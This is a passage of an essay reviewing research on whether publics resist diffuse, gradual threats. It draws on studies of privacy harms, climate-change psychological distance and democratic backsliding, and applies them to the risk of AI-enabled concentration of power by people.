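Solove replied in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007) that most privacy problems produce no dead bodies, so anyone who insists on them will overlook most of the harm. Privacy often erodes through many small acts by different people and organisations, much as pollution builds up. Danielle Citron and Solove argued in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that a single misuse of data may harm each person very little, but the total harm can be large when thousands of companies do it to millions of people. Citron and Solove criticised American courts for dismissing such cases because no individual can prove a sufficient injury.

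The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Solove and Citron make a good case that a harm can be serious without an injury, and that the law should recognise it. Bartow's complaint was about persuasion, and a serious harm can still leave people unmoved. Solove and Citron's reply even supports the pessimistic view that publics fail to react, because it describes the loss of privacy as a diffuse harm, which has the threshold problem that Smuha described for AI.

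American legislation supports Bartow only in part. In 1994 Congress restricted access to personal details in motor vehicle records, several years after an obsessed fan obtained actress Rebecca Schaeffer's address from such records and murdered her. But Congress had already protected video rental records in 1988, after a newspaper printed a list of films rented by the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Nobody was hurt in that case, but a well-known name and an easily understood intrusion were enough to prompt a law, perhaps because members of Congress also rented videos.

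Both laws covered the type of record involved in the scandal but left out most other personal data. Some AI laws have also followed cases with named victims. A public that responds to one victim at a time may win protection against a repeat of the last abuse, while the people gaining power move on to something the law doesn't cover.

### A culprit with a face

Concentrated power may have no identifiable victim, but people could well have someone specific to blame, since the heads of governments and large AI companies are already famous. Anger at these leaders might partly replace sympathy for a victim as a reason to care.

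Small and Loewenstein, in *The Devil You Know* (2005), tested whether identification increases anger as well as sympathy. In their experiment, as Blanke and Twardawski describe it in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, players could put money into a shared pot that benefited everyone, or keep it and profit at the others' expense. Contributors could then spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who had not contributed. They felt more anger and punished more heavily when the selfish player was identified, even though the identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. Small and Loewenstein suggest that identified targets provoke stronger emotional reactions of every kind. Punishing cost the players money, so the result is closer to mobilization than a stated opinion would be.

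Later studies have not settled whether the effect is real. Blanke and Twardawski cite a 2009 study in which Baron and Ritov expected harsher punishment for identified offenders and found the opposite. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues (2017) found that people were more lenient towards identified offenders in minor cases such as littering and breach of contract. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir studied accusations of sexual harassment. When they identified the accused person, fewer participants thought harassment had occurred, and support for measures against the accused fell. None of these studies repeated the original game, so they show that the effect doesn't apply everywhere, not that the first result was false.

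Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the effect of identifying an offender depends on whether the punisher is also the victim. Players in the 2005 game had lost money because of the person they punished, whereas participants in the studies that found leniency were judging wrongs done to others. Identifying the offender may make victims angrier, but may lead bystanders to see a person with reasons. Consistent with this, Kogut (2011) found that participants who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more, while those assigned no perspective wanted to punish one less. Blanke and Twardawski designed a direct test in which people read about a pickpocket who had robbed either them or someone else. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, approved the plan before data collection began, so the plan provides a hypothesis but no new evidence.

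Four experiments reported in a conference abstract, *Of facts and faces* (2025), complicate this explanation. Bystanders could punish an offender or compensate a victim. Seeing the offender's photograph made them punish more, contrary to the idea that identification makes bystanders lenient. A name and a personal fact without a photograph made no difference.

If the distinction between victims and bystanders is right, people's reaction to a powerful culprit would depend on whether they feel personally wronged. In the Apex scenario, someone who has lost a job to automation might be angry at the executives and blame them by name. Someone whose income has tripled may judge the executives as a bystander would, and could then find their conduct more forgivable if they are familiar figures.

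These experiments also gave participants an offence and a suspect. When power becomes concentrated, the public would first have to agree that someone had done something wrong, and many people may admire a successful executive who has broken no law. An open power grab is most likely to have a recognisable culprit, but there may be none if economic forces concentrate power.

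## What does inaction on climate change show?

The pessimistic argument's second premise is that distance and abstraction weaken concern and action. The evidence for it comes mostly from research on climate change. Greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere, many of their effects take decades to appear, and nobody can say exactly who will suffer or how much. The world has been slow to act on global warming. If people have done too little because warming feels far away, they may fail to resist a gradual loss of freedom for the same reason.

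### The case for distance

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert's blog post *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006) argues that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, and that terrorism has all four while global warming has none. People pay close attention to what others intend, but nobody intends the climate to change. Gilbert wrote that this is why people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills at least 250,000 people a year. People also get angry when someone breaks a moral rule, but no society has moral rules about atmospheric chemistry. They react quickly to immediate danger, whereas warming mostly threatens their future. Finally, they tend not to notice changes that happen slowly enough.

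Gilbert's essay gives plausible reasons but little evidence. He wrote that the answers came to him quickly and that he wasn't sure he had ever consciously thought about the question before. Only one of his four reasons, the one about immediate danger, concerns distance, so the other three could lead people to ignore global warming even if it felt close.

In early 2010, interviewers for *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) asked 1,822 people across Great Britain when and where they expected climate change to have effects, whom it would affect and how certain it was. People were more concerned if they thought it would affect their own area and people like themselves, if they expected the effects sooner, and if they had fewer doubts about it. Answers to the questions about distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, a strong relationship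 for a survey. People who saw climate change as closer also said they were more prepared to use less energy. Spence concluded, in the University of Nottingham's *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, that people would be more likely to act sustainably if researchers and campaigners made climate change "more real" for them. *Climate Change From a Distance* lists several other studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it.

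But the figure of 54% probably exaggerates the importance of distance. Construal-level theory counts unlikely events as distant, so Spence and colleagues included a measure of uncertainty, which covered whether people thought that others exaggerated the seriousness of climate change, that scientists disagreed about it, or that it had natural causes. Someone who thinks the problem is exaggerated will worry about it less, however soon the effects are supposed to arrive, so part of the relationship may reflect ordinary disbelief.

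The survey also can't show whether distance affects concern or the reverse, since people who already worry about the climate may pay more attention to local floods and conclude that climate change has reached them. Distance was less strongly related to people's willingness to save energy than to their concern, and distance and concern together explained only about a quarter of the variation in that willingness. Contrary to the general pattern, people who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were, all else being equal, more prepared to cut their energy use, perhaps because they felt responsible for harm to others.

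### Most people think it has already started

The British survey also gives little support to the idea that most people see climate change as remote. About 41% of respondents thought Britain was already feeling the effects, and very few expected the effects to be more than 50 years away. About 53% thought their local area was likely to be affected, while 30% did not. The environmental news outlet Grist reports that the paper on the survey became widely cited for the opposite finding.

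*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) systematically reviews the evidence on whether people see climate change as distant, whether those who do are less likely to act, and whether making it feel closer leads to more action.

*Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports on 27 opinion polls from around the world on how distant climate change seems. In 12 of them, consistent majorities thought climate change was already happening, or would be within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives. A 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries found that nearly 70% saw it as a threat to their own country within 20 years, and 41% considered that threat very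 serious. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that global warming had already begun.

The percentages depend heavily on the wording. In a British poll that asked whether climate change had already affected people significantly, only 21% said yes. Someone who has noticed warmer summers can truthfully say that climate change affects her everyday life without feeling in danger. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports that people still tend to expect climate change to harm others more than themselves, and that this has persisted in the US even though communities across the country have felt its effects. Many people may therefore see climate change as present but not very threatening to them.

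Still, if most people already think climate change is happening where they live, as polls suggest, distance can't be the main reason the public as a whole has done too little. It could explain why some people do less than others, but the evidence for this is mixed. Some of the studies in the review found that people who saw climate change as more distant did less about it or supported climate policies less. Others found no relationship, and a few found that people who saw it as distant did more. Like the British respondents who thought about developing countries, some people expected severe consequences for society but mild ones for themselves, and strongly supported climate policies.

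### Experiments that bring the threat closer

A better test is to make climate change feel closer to some people, chosen at random, and see whether they do more about it. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found 30 studies that tried something like this, for example by showing people videos of local or faraway impacts. More than 80% found no evidence that doing so increased support for environmental policies, donations or greener habits. This is a poor record for a method that many guides to climate communication recommend. But small studies can easily miss small effects, and some of the attempts may not have changed how distant climate change felt.

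*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) has both problems, but it also argues that campaigners had misunderstood construal-level theory. According to the theory, distance changes what people base their decisions on, but doesn't necessarily make them less willing to act. People who think about nearby effects should rely more on concrete, immediate reactions such as fear, while people who think about distant effects should rely more on general beliefs, such as scepticism about whether humans are changing the climate.

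In the first experiment, 80 British psychology students read about climate change either in the UK or around the world. On a five-point scale, average support for policies to limit climate change was 3.58 in the UK group and 3.54 in the world group, and average willingness to take personal action was 3.43 in both. But the two groups seemed to judge the risks differently. In the UK group, more fearful students thought the effects of climate change were more likely, while scepticism made no clear difference. In the world group, more sceptical students thought the effects were much less likely, and fear made no clear difference.

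In the second experiment, 330 UK residents read a text about either the UK or the world and watched either a frightening video or a calmer one. The local text made people think the risks to themselves and their area were slightly higher (3.49 compared with 3.31 out of 5), but it had practically no effect on support for policies or willingness to act. Brügger and colleagues had predicted that fear would affect decisions more among people who had read the local text. The frightening video did make people more afraid, but its effect on decisions was no greater in that group. The predicted pattern appeared only in people's own reports of fear, which were more closely related to perceived risk and willingness to act among those who had read the local text.

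These results are weak evidence that distance changes what people rely on. People who report more fear may differ in other ways, such as how attached they are to the place where they live, and some of the results barely reached statistical significance. Students who read about the UK also didn't think more concretely than the others on the researchers' test. In the second experiment, the local text made climate change feel only marginally closer. The experiments show that repeatedly mentioning people's own country doesn't make them more willing to act, but they can't rule out that a large change in felt distance would.

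If the pattern is real, though, campaigners who make a threat feel distant would do the most harm among people who already doubt it, and making it feel close would help only if it frightened those doubters. A citizen might dismiss warnings about AI-enabled power concentration in the distant future because she trusts the government and the companies involved. Evidence of a specific abuse nearby might matter more to her than her general opinion of the government.

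### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test. They asked experts to propose ways to increase belief in climate change and action against it, then tested 11 of the proposals on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one intervention or to a control group that read an unrelated literary text. The groups averaged about 5,000 people, so the study could detect small effects that most earlier experiments would have missed.

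Making climate change feel closer increased belief in it more than any other intervention. But the increase was only 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 94% probability that the true effect was between 1.6 and 2.9. Average belief was already about 86, which left little room for it to rise. The intervention also increased support for climate policies, mainly among people who already believed in climate change to some extent. Sceptics became somewhat more likely to believe in it but no more likely to support policies. Policy support increased most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future about what they are doing now to limit climate change.

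The researchers also tested whether people would make an effort to help the climate. Participants could do a deliberately tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for each page completed, up to eight. None of the interventions led people to plant more trees, and those who received the distance intervention appeared to plant fewer.

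The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have had less time or patience left. The reduction therefore doesn't show that feeling close to climate change makes people give up. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the distance intervention was not one of them. The researchers also suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences might make planting a few trees seem futile, but their data can't confirm this.

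*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* interprets the same results more favourably. It notes that the distance intervention had the largest effect on belief, and argues that the letter worked by reducing social distance, because it connected people with a future generation. If so, reducing distance was the most effective approach for both belief and policy support. But people who wrote the letter also had to describe their own efforts, which could have made them more committed to the cause whether or not the future felt closer. Even on the most favourable interpretation, the effect was two or three points out of 100.

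The second premise therefore needs to distinguish between concern and action. Distance has a small effect on what people believe, and possibly on which policies they support, but there is hardly any evidence that it affects how much effort they make. The experiments also measured mostly private behaviour and opinions rather than mobilization. Someone's willingness to search through numbers to plant trees may not predict whether they would join a protest.

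### Other reasons for doing too little

If most people believe in climate change and want governments to act, something else must be holding them back. They may be free-riding, or leaving the effort to others, like the farmers in Olson's example. A free-rider who is certain that the sea will flood her street may keep driving, but she has good reason to support a law that makes everyone drive less. Psychological distance, by contrast, should weaken support for the law as well, because the flood would still seem remote.

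Support for climate policies was high in the 63-country study, averaging about 72 out of 100, with a clear majority in every country. This fits free-riding better than psychological distance as an explanation for inaction. But respondents didn't have to pay for the policies they supported, so some of that support might disappear if a policy raised fuel prices. People were also more generous than strict free-riders would be, since about half completed all eight pages of the tree-planting task even though they gained nothing from it personally.

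People may also doubt that their actions would work. Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist at UNSW Sydney, argues in *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* that campaigners should worry less about distance and more about whether people think they can act and that acting would help. In Olson's terms, this means raising people's estimate of *p*, the difference one more participant makes, rather than of the benefit *b*. In the second experiment by Brügger and colleagues, reading about the UK didn't change people's confidence in their own ability to act or in the effectiveness of climate measures. If doubts about effectiveness were the main obstacle, it would make sense that the local text didn't make people more willing to act.

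The direct evidence for Newell's suggestion is modest. One of the 11 interventions in the 63-country study told people about effective collective action. Like the distance intervention, it increased belief and policy support but not tree planting. Newell's strongest argument may come from Australia, where the proportion of people who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. He thinks the bushfires of 2019 and 2020 almost certainly contributed, but doubts that calling this a reduction in psychological distance explains anything more. A pessimist could reply that it took a disaster to raise concern that much, and that a gradual concentration of power may produce no comparable disaster.

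### Underestimating how many others care

People may also hold back because they think few others share their concern. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but respondents on average guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. Grist describes research showing that Americans also tend to think only a minority supports policies such as a carbon tax, when most do. Van Valkengoed suggests that constantly repeating that the public sees climate change as distant may make this misperception worse, because it tells worried people that they are unusual.

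Unlike psychological distance, this explanation depends on what people believe about each other. Someone could feel that climate change is close and still do nothing because she expects no one else to act. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues that supports this. Making climate change feel closer in time didn't lead people to behave more sustainably unless they were also told that others were acting, and telling them this wasn't enough on its own. With both, people intended to behave more sustainably and reported doing so over the following weeks.

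But correcting the misperception doesn't reliably lead to action. In the 63-country study, telling people how many others shared their concern had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share information about the climate. It also reduced tree planting, although tree planting increased when the researchers adjusted for the time the message took. One short message may not be enough to change an impression formed over years. People might also behave much the same even if they judged others' concern accurately.

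### Organised opposition

Some of the inaction may have little to do with public psychology. Fossil fuel companies are the kind of small group that Olson expected to lobby effectively, and they could block laws that most people support. This would explain why progress is slow even though support for climate policies is high, which psychological distance can't explain on its own.

Organised interests can also influence what people think they should do. BP was the first to develop and promote tools that calculate an individual's carbon footprint. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many interventions, found that telling people about their carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour. Vlasceanu and colleagues note that presenting climate change as a problem for individuals can make people feel helpless and worry that others are free-riding.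 BP's promotion of these tools doesn't prove that it wanted this result, but people busy measuring their own emissions may pay less attention to companies' emissions.

Experiments on individuals can't measure how much organised opposition matters. That would require comparing what the public wants with what legislators do, and tracing who influenced the legislators. Researchers therefore have better evidence against psychological distance as the main explanation than for any particular alternative. The alternatives can also reinforce each other. If lobbyists repeatedly defeat popular laws, people may conclude that action doesn't work and that few others wanted the laws.

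### What carries over to threats to freedom

Climate change shows that a diffuse threat can become a majority concern without an identifiable victim or a single start date. But climate change is easier to detect than AI-enabled power concentration. Scientists can measure the temperature, and a UN panel of climate experts concluded in the mid-1990s that humans had begun to affect it. There is no equivalent measure of how much power a company or government has over everyone else, and no comparable body that could tell the public when that power has become dangerous.

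Going by Gilbert's list, power concentration should cause more alarm than warming does, because someone may intend it and it can violate moral rules about fairness and consent. Gilbert wrote that stopping climate change would be America's top priority if a brutal dictator had caused it. The comparison works best for a deliberate power grab, since power that builds up through economic competition may be no more intentional than carbon emissions.

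Unlike the climate, people who seek power can also adapt to public attention. They can wait until it has moved elsewhere, offer concessions to divide opponents, or present a dangerous measure as a safety precaution. Fossil fuel companies can use similar tactics to protect their business. The executives in the Apex scenario could do more, because both the government and the citizens who might object get advice from the executives' own products.

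The two threats also require different kinds of action. Limiting climate change means changing how nearly everyone travels, heats their home and eats, so it can fail even when people support it in principle. Blocking the Apex merger would take one decision by one government, and most citizens wouldn't have to change their habits. But the government might still refuse if it feared giving its rivals an advantage, much as a country may hesitate to cut emissions while others keep polluting.

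People underestimate how many others worry about climate change, but they may not make the same mistake about threats to their freedom. Accurate climate polls can encourage worried people because most others are worried too. In Turkey in 2010, some of the democrats who feared the constitutional amendments knew from polls that most of the public did not. Publicizing accurate polls helps a movement only when its concern is already widespread.

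Delay could also have much worse consequences when the threat is to freedom. People who respond late to global warming face more damage and higher costs, but they can still vote, strike and protest for lower emissions. If they respond late to a concentration of power, these methods may no longer work. In 1997, almost half of Americans already thought global warming had begun, and decades later the response is still too slow. In the Apex scenario, the executives effectively control the council only six years after the first system that can do AI research as well as humans.

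## Do people react less when a threat grows by small steps?

Gilbert's last reason for indifference to global warming was that people tend not to notice changes that happen slowly enough. Levitsky and Ziblatt make a similar claim about democracies that decay without a decisive moment. The popular image for both is the boiling frog, which would jump out of hot water but stays and dies in a pot that heats up gradually.

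People might fail to react to a gradual threat because they don't notice it, or because they notice each step and get used to it. A warning could still prompt a reaction from people who haven't noticed a gradual loss of freedom, but it would do less for those who have got used to it, because they already know the facts. Research on the weather gives some idea of how quickly people get used to change, while the political experiments mostly measure how people react to steps that researchers describe to them.

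### Getting used to unusual weather

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter to measure how long people keep finding unusual weather remarkable. They collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States, published between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They compared these counts with local temperatures going back to 1981. Because some counties had warmed much more than others, and by different amounts in different months, they could compare places where a given temperature was new with places where it had become common.

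People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but this reaction soon faded as such weather recurred. In the cold part of the year, a week 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even sooner, although that estimate is less precise and covers only humid conditions. Moore and colleagues conclude that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago, especially the more recent of those years.

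People might stop mentioning extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To test this, the researchers measured the emotional tone of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still made people unhappy after they stopped finding it surprising.

This habit could hide a very large change. In a scenario with high greenhouse gas emissions, American temperatures would rise far above their 1981–2010 average during this century. But if people kept comparing each year with the last few, a typical year would seem only slightly warm, and about one year in four would seem cooler than expected.

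If people judged governments the same way, they might accept a measure that would have shocked them ten years earlier, as long as slightly milder ones had come in between. In the Apex scenario, citizens in 2035 would compare the Oversight Council with the government they had between 2027 and 2033, and the council already existed for part of that time. The persistent bad mood is more encouraging for anyone hoping for resistance, because a loss that people no longer talk about may still bother them, and a campaign could appeal to that dissatisfaction.

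Twitter posts show what people find worth mentioning, which is different from what they know. Most people think climate change is happening, even though unusual weather quickly stops surprising them. They presumably learned about it from scientists and the news, so they didn't have to remember the winters of the 1980s. A person's short memory matters less when somebody else keeps a record. Changes to the law are well recorded, because a statute has a date and a text that opponents can compare with the previous version, but informal influence leaves a much poorer record.

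### A lake that freezes or doesn't

The same slow change can look bigger or smaller depending on what the record measures. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town where residents skated on the local lake in winter. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen over completely each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both. The study later appeared in Nature Human Behaviour as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

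On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures (an effect of about d = 0.4). The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The difference in impact ratings also appeared in a replication with 440 people, in an experiment that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in one that used real records of temperatures and frozen lakes.

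One explanation is that a yes-or-no record gives the impression of a sudden break. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake record thought there had been a marked departure from the usual pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of data with a constant rate of change. People who saw the lake record also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed break. In both groups, those who thought they saw a break rated the impact of climate change higher.

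A statistical model that looks for the most likely break in a series tended to produce the same illusion. Winter temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so the model could fit a gradual rise as ordinary variation. That fit worked less well for a lake that used to freeze almost every year and then often didn't. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the study for general readers, mentions emotional connection as another possible cause of the effect. People can more easily regret no longer being able to skate on the lake than a degree or two of warming.

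Some political changes are also yes-or-no, such as whether any court ruled against the government this year, while others are matters of degree, such as the share of computing power that one company controls. People may therefore underestimate a loss that happens by degrees, but they wouldn't necessarily miss it. Even the temperature group rated the town's climate impact at 6.6, and more than half of that group in the later experiment thought they saw a break that wasn't there.

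However, these participants saw 80 years of data on a single page. People who live through a change see it one year at a time and have to remember the earlier years. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in Florida in which many residents failed to detect how temperatures had risen over five years, and their political loyalties and other beliefs had more influence on how much risk they perceived.

### Watching someone else's misconduct grow

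*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, is the study usually cited for the claim that people overlook gradual wrongdoing. Participants had to approve or reject other people's estimates of how much money was in jars of pennies. Gino and Bazerman reported that participants were less likely to object when the estimates became inflated gradually than when they jumped all at once. The task resembles the political problem because participants were monitoring someone else who had a reason to cheat.

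But in 2023 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had manipulated data in four papers Gino had co-authored. Harvard concluded that she had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino has denied falsifying data. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but its findings should carry little weight unless independent researchers can reproduce them.

Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption: Slippery Slope or Steep Cliff?*, found a different pattern when they studied people's own corruption. In four experiments, participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act if they could do so straight away than if they had begun with minor ones. So small steps don't always make it easier to go further.

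The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. Someone who considers paying a bribe has to justify it to herself, and may find one large offence easier to excuse than a series of them. A citizen watching a politician only has to decide whether to object. The 2017 results are therefore better evidence about how an official might become corrupt than about whether the public would notice.

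### A law that makes a power grab possible

Clayton's working paper *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (2022) tested whether people recognise the danger in a groundwork action. Her 2024 Stanford dissertation covers the same subject. For the 2022 study, she registered her predictions before collecting the data, then randomly assigned 2,914 American Democrats and Republicans to read about one of three situations in another state.

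In the groundwork version, one party passed a measure that let the state legislature review ballot counting and accept or reject election results. Clayton based the measure on a bill introduced in Arizona in 2022. The power-grab version included the same text and added that the party lost the next election, claimed with very little evidence that it was rigged, and used the measure to reject the results and call another vote. A control group read about something that did not threaten democracy.

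| What people read about | Called it a threat to democracy | Supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| Groundwork action | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| Groundwork action and power grab | 75.1% | about a third |

Most people recognised the groundwork action as a threat before anyone had abused it. It raised the proportion who saw a threat by 21 percentage points compared with the control, about two-thirds of the 31-point increase from the full power grab. People also reported less fear and anger after reading about the groundwork action alone, and were less likely to think the party was trying to take control.

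Clayton thinks the gap shows that citizens have a limited ability to anticipate power grabs, which makes it easier for ambitious politicians to take small steps. But part of the gap may be sensible, because a legislature that can reject election results might never do so, and it is reasonable to worry more about one that has. The support figures are better evidence for her interpretation, since almost 45% of people approved of a measure that could so obviously be abused. People who knew more about politics were about as likely as others to see a threat in the groundwork action, and a college degree made no significant difference.

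Real groundwork actions are often less obvious than this one. Clayton describes how Hungary's government enlarged a top court and changed how it nominated judges before appointing loyalists to the new positions. In Ecuador, the president sued a major newspaper for defamation. People can easily guess what might go wrong when they read about a legislature overruling voters, but the danger in a lawsuit or a new nomination procedure depends on what the government does afterwards.

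Some evidence suggests that people are better at recognising threats to elections than other threats. *How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment with 1,000 people in each of five countries: the UK, the US, Germany, Denmark and Spain. Participants read fictional newspaper articles about small attacks on fair elections, civil liberties or the rule of law in their own country. They could detect the erosion of democracy, but mostly when it concerned elections. The abstract calls these results "very preliminary". If they hold up, Clayton's figures would be too optimistic for AI-enabled power concentration, which could happen without any change to how elections work.

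### What officials say about the step

Politicians rarely present a groundwork action as neutrally as a researcher does. When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a restrictive voting law, his office said it would keep elections accessible and secure. Clayton therefore ran a second experiment with a new sample of 2,694 people. They all read about the groundwork measure, but some also read a statement in which a politician who had sponsored it claimed that it would strengthen democracy, either by preventing voter fraud or by protecting voting rights.

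Without a justification, 68% of people considered the measure a threat to democracy. This fell to 53% when the politician mentioned fraud and 55% when he mentioned voting rights. Support for the measure rose from 34% to 49% with the fraud justification and to 43% with the voting rights one. A few sentences from an invented politician reduced the share who saw a threat by 13 to 15 points, more than the ten-point difference between the groundwork action and the power grab in the first experiment. This suggests that how officials explain a step may matter at least as much as how small it is.

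Nobody in the scenario contradicted the politician, however, and a real opposition party probably would. Support for the groundwork measure without justification was 44.5% in the first experiment and 34% in the second, although the text was the same and the surveys were less than two months apart. Comparing groups within each experiment is therefore safer than treating any of the percentages as a measure of American opinion. Partisanship also had a strong influence, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported the measure when their own party had passed it.

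### Six steps by one governor

Clayton's participants gave one opinion each, so her experiments can't show how people react as the steps accumulate. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor of their own state who shared their party and their views on several policies. (Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party.) Participants read about six of the governor's actions, described as three months apart. After each one, they said whether they would vote in a recall election to remove him before his term ended.

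Yeung chose the six undemocratic actions after asking another 1,568 people how harmful various actions would be to democracy. From the mildest to the most harmful, the governor:

1. barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help to run elections;
2. supervised criminal investigations of politicians and their associates;
3. banned rallies by extremists from the opposing party in the state capital;
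4. ruled by executive order when opposing legislators wouldn't pass the laws he wanted;
5. signed a redistricting plan that gave his party extra seats although it was falling in the polls;
6. proposed abolishing the bipartisan election commission so that his party would have more control over elections.

One group read about these actions in this order of rising severity, another in the reverse order and a third in a mixed order. A control group read about six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the state budget.

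Either rising or falling severity could plausibly have protected the governor. He could hide his intentions until later by starting with mild actions, or lower people's expectations by starting with the worst one, so that everything he did afterwards would seem moderate. In the original plan, Yeung predicted that rising severity would work best for the governor.

People were quicker to vote to remove a governor who started with the worst action. Among those who had not yet voted for removal, the chance of doing so in any given period was 32% higher when the severity of the actions fell over time than when it rose (95% interval 20% to 45%). After the first action, about 52% of the falling-severity group had voted for removal, compared with 30% of the rising-severity group. After two actions, the figures were about 68% and 46%.

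Rising severity delayed the reaction, but the order made almost no difference to how many people eventually turned against him. By the end, 18 to 19% had never voted for removal, whichever order they had seen, compared with 40% in the control group.

Yeung's results could arise without people getting used to anything, if each person has a fixed limit and votes to remove the governor the first time an action exceeds it. Someone who objects only to abolishing the election commission would vote for removal after the first action in the falling order and after the last one in the rising order. After six actions, everyone has read about the same things, so equal numbers would have turned against the governor in every group. The rising group did not have more people who remained loyal, as it should have if the mild actions had made people more tolerant of the severe ones.

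Yeung suggests two other explanations. People may weigh their first impression of the governor heavily, or they may add up his offences until the total becomes too much. Adding them up would also produce similar numbers at the end.

The results for the mixed group are another reason to doubt that steady escalation is especially good at keeping people calm. In any given period, people in the rising group were only 4.4% less likely to turn against the governor than people in the mixed group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This went against Yeung's prediction. A governor seems to benefit from not starting with his worst action, but the order of his later actions may matter little.

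The actions were also fairly similar in severity. On a scale from 0 to 100, people had rated the mildest action 50 on average and the most harmful 68. Yeung deliberately left out extreme acts such as political violence. People might still get used to misconduct that escalates for longer and more sharply than it did in this study.

Yeung's results also suggest that earlier researchers mistook caution for indifference. In most experiments, people judge an undemocratic politician only once, and researchers count those who don't reject him as failing to defend democracy. But a single action may not reveal what a politician intends, and some people may want to see what he does next. Of the 497 people in the falling group who did not vote to remove the politician after his first action, a third voted to remove him after the second. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable as long as the politician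 can still be removed later.

The removal rate of about 81% overstates the public's response to undemocratic acts. About 60% of the control group also voted at least once to remove a governor, even though theirs had done nothing undemocratic. When a survey gives people six chances to remove someone, with no consequences for themselves, many will eventually take one. The 21-point difference between the control group and the others is therefore a better measure of the response.

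Yeung also counted people as having turned against the governor from their first vote for removal, even if they later changed their minds. This could hide some forgiveness in the falling group, where later actions were milder. Real recalls are also much harder to achieve. Californians have tried to recall their governor 55 times since 1913 and have removed only Gray Davis.

### Would people notice the steps at all?

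The main limit of Yeung's experiment is that he told people about every step. They read six short, neutral descriptions with no other news to distract them, so they had little chance to miss or forget anything. Neither his experiment nor Clayton's experiments can show whether people would have noticed the steps in ordinary life.

Yeung argues that a governor's rivals would have good reason to remind voters of what he had done. This is plausible where opposition parties and newspapers are strong, but those are often among the first targets of a government that wants to stay in power. Yeung's participants also went through more than a year of fictional events in a single survey. In Moore's data, people took several years to get used to unusual temperatures, so a single survey would miss any similar process in politics. Finally, Yeung's governor never made himself harder to remove, while some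 formal models of small steps assume that a politician can do this before citizens realise what he is planning.

These political experiments also don't compare a gradual loss of freedom with a sudden one of the same size. Clayton compared an early step with its eventual consequence, while Yeung changed the order of a governor's six actions. A direct test would tell one group about all six actions at once and another group about them over several months, then ask both what they thought of the governor. Gino and Bazerman's penny experiments did compare gradual with abrupt change, so the doubts about Gino's work leave a large gap in the evidence.

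People may also react differently when the politicians are real. *Democratic Transgressions Embedded in Reality*, a preprint, reports surveys from the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. Respondents supported undemocratic acts that had really happened substantially more than the hypothetical acts researchers usually ask about, so Clayton and Yeung may have overestimated how many people would object. But support for real acts was also easier to reduce than support for hypothetical ones. Clayton has gone on to test whether teaching people the warning signs makes them more alert, as described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Educating Citizens about Democratic Backsliding Increase Engagement with Democracy?*.

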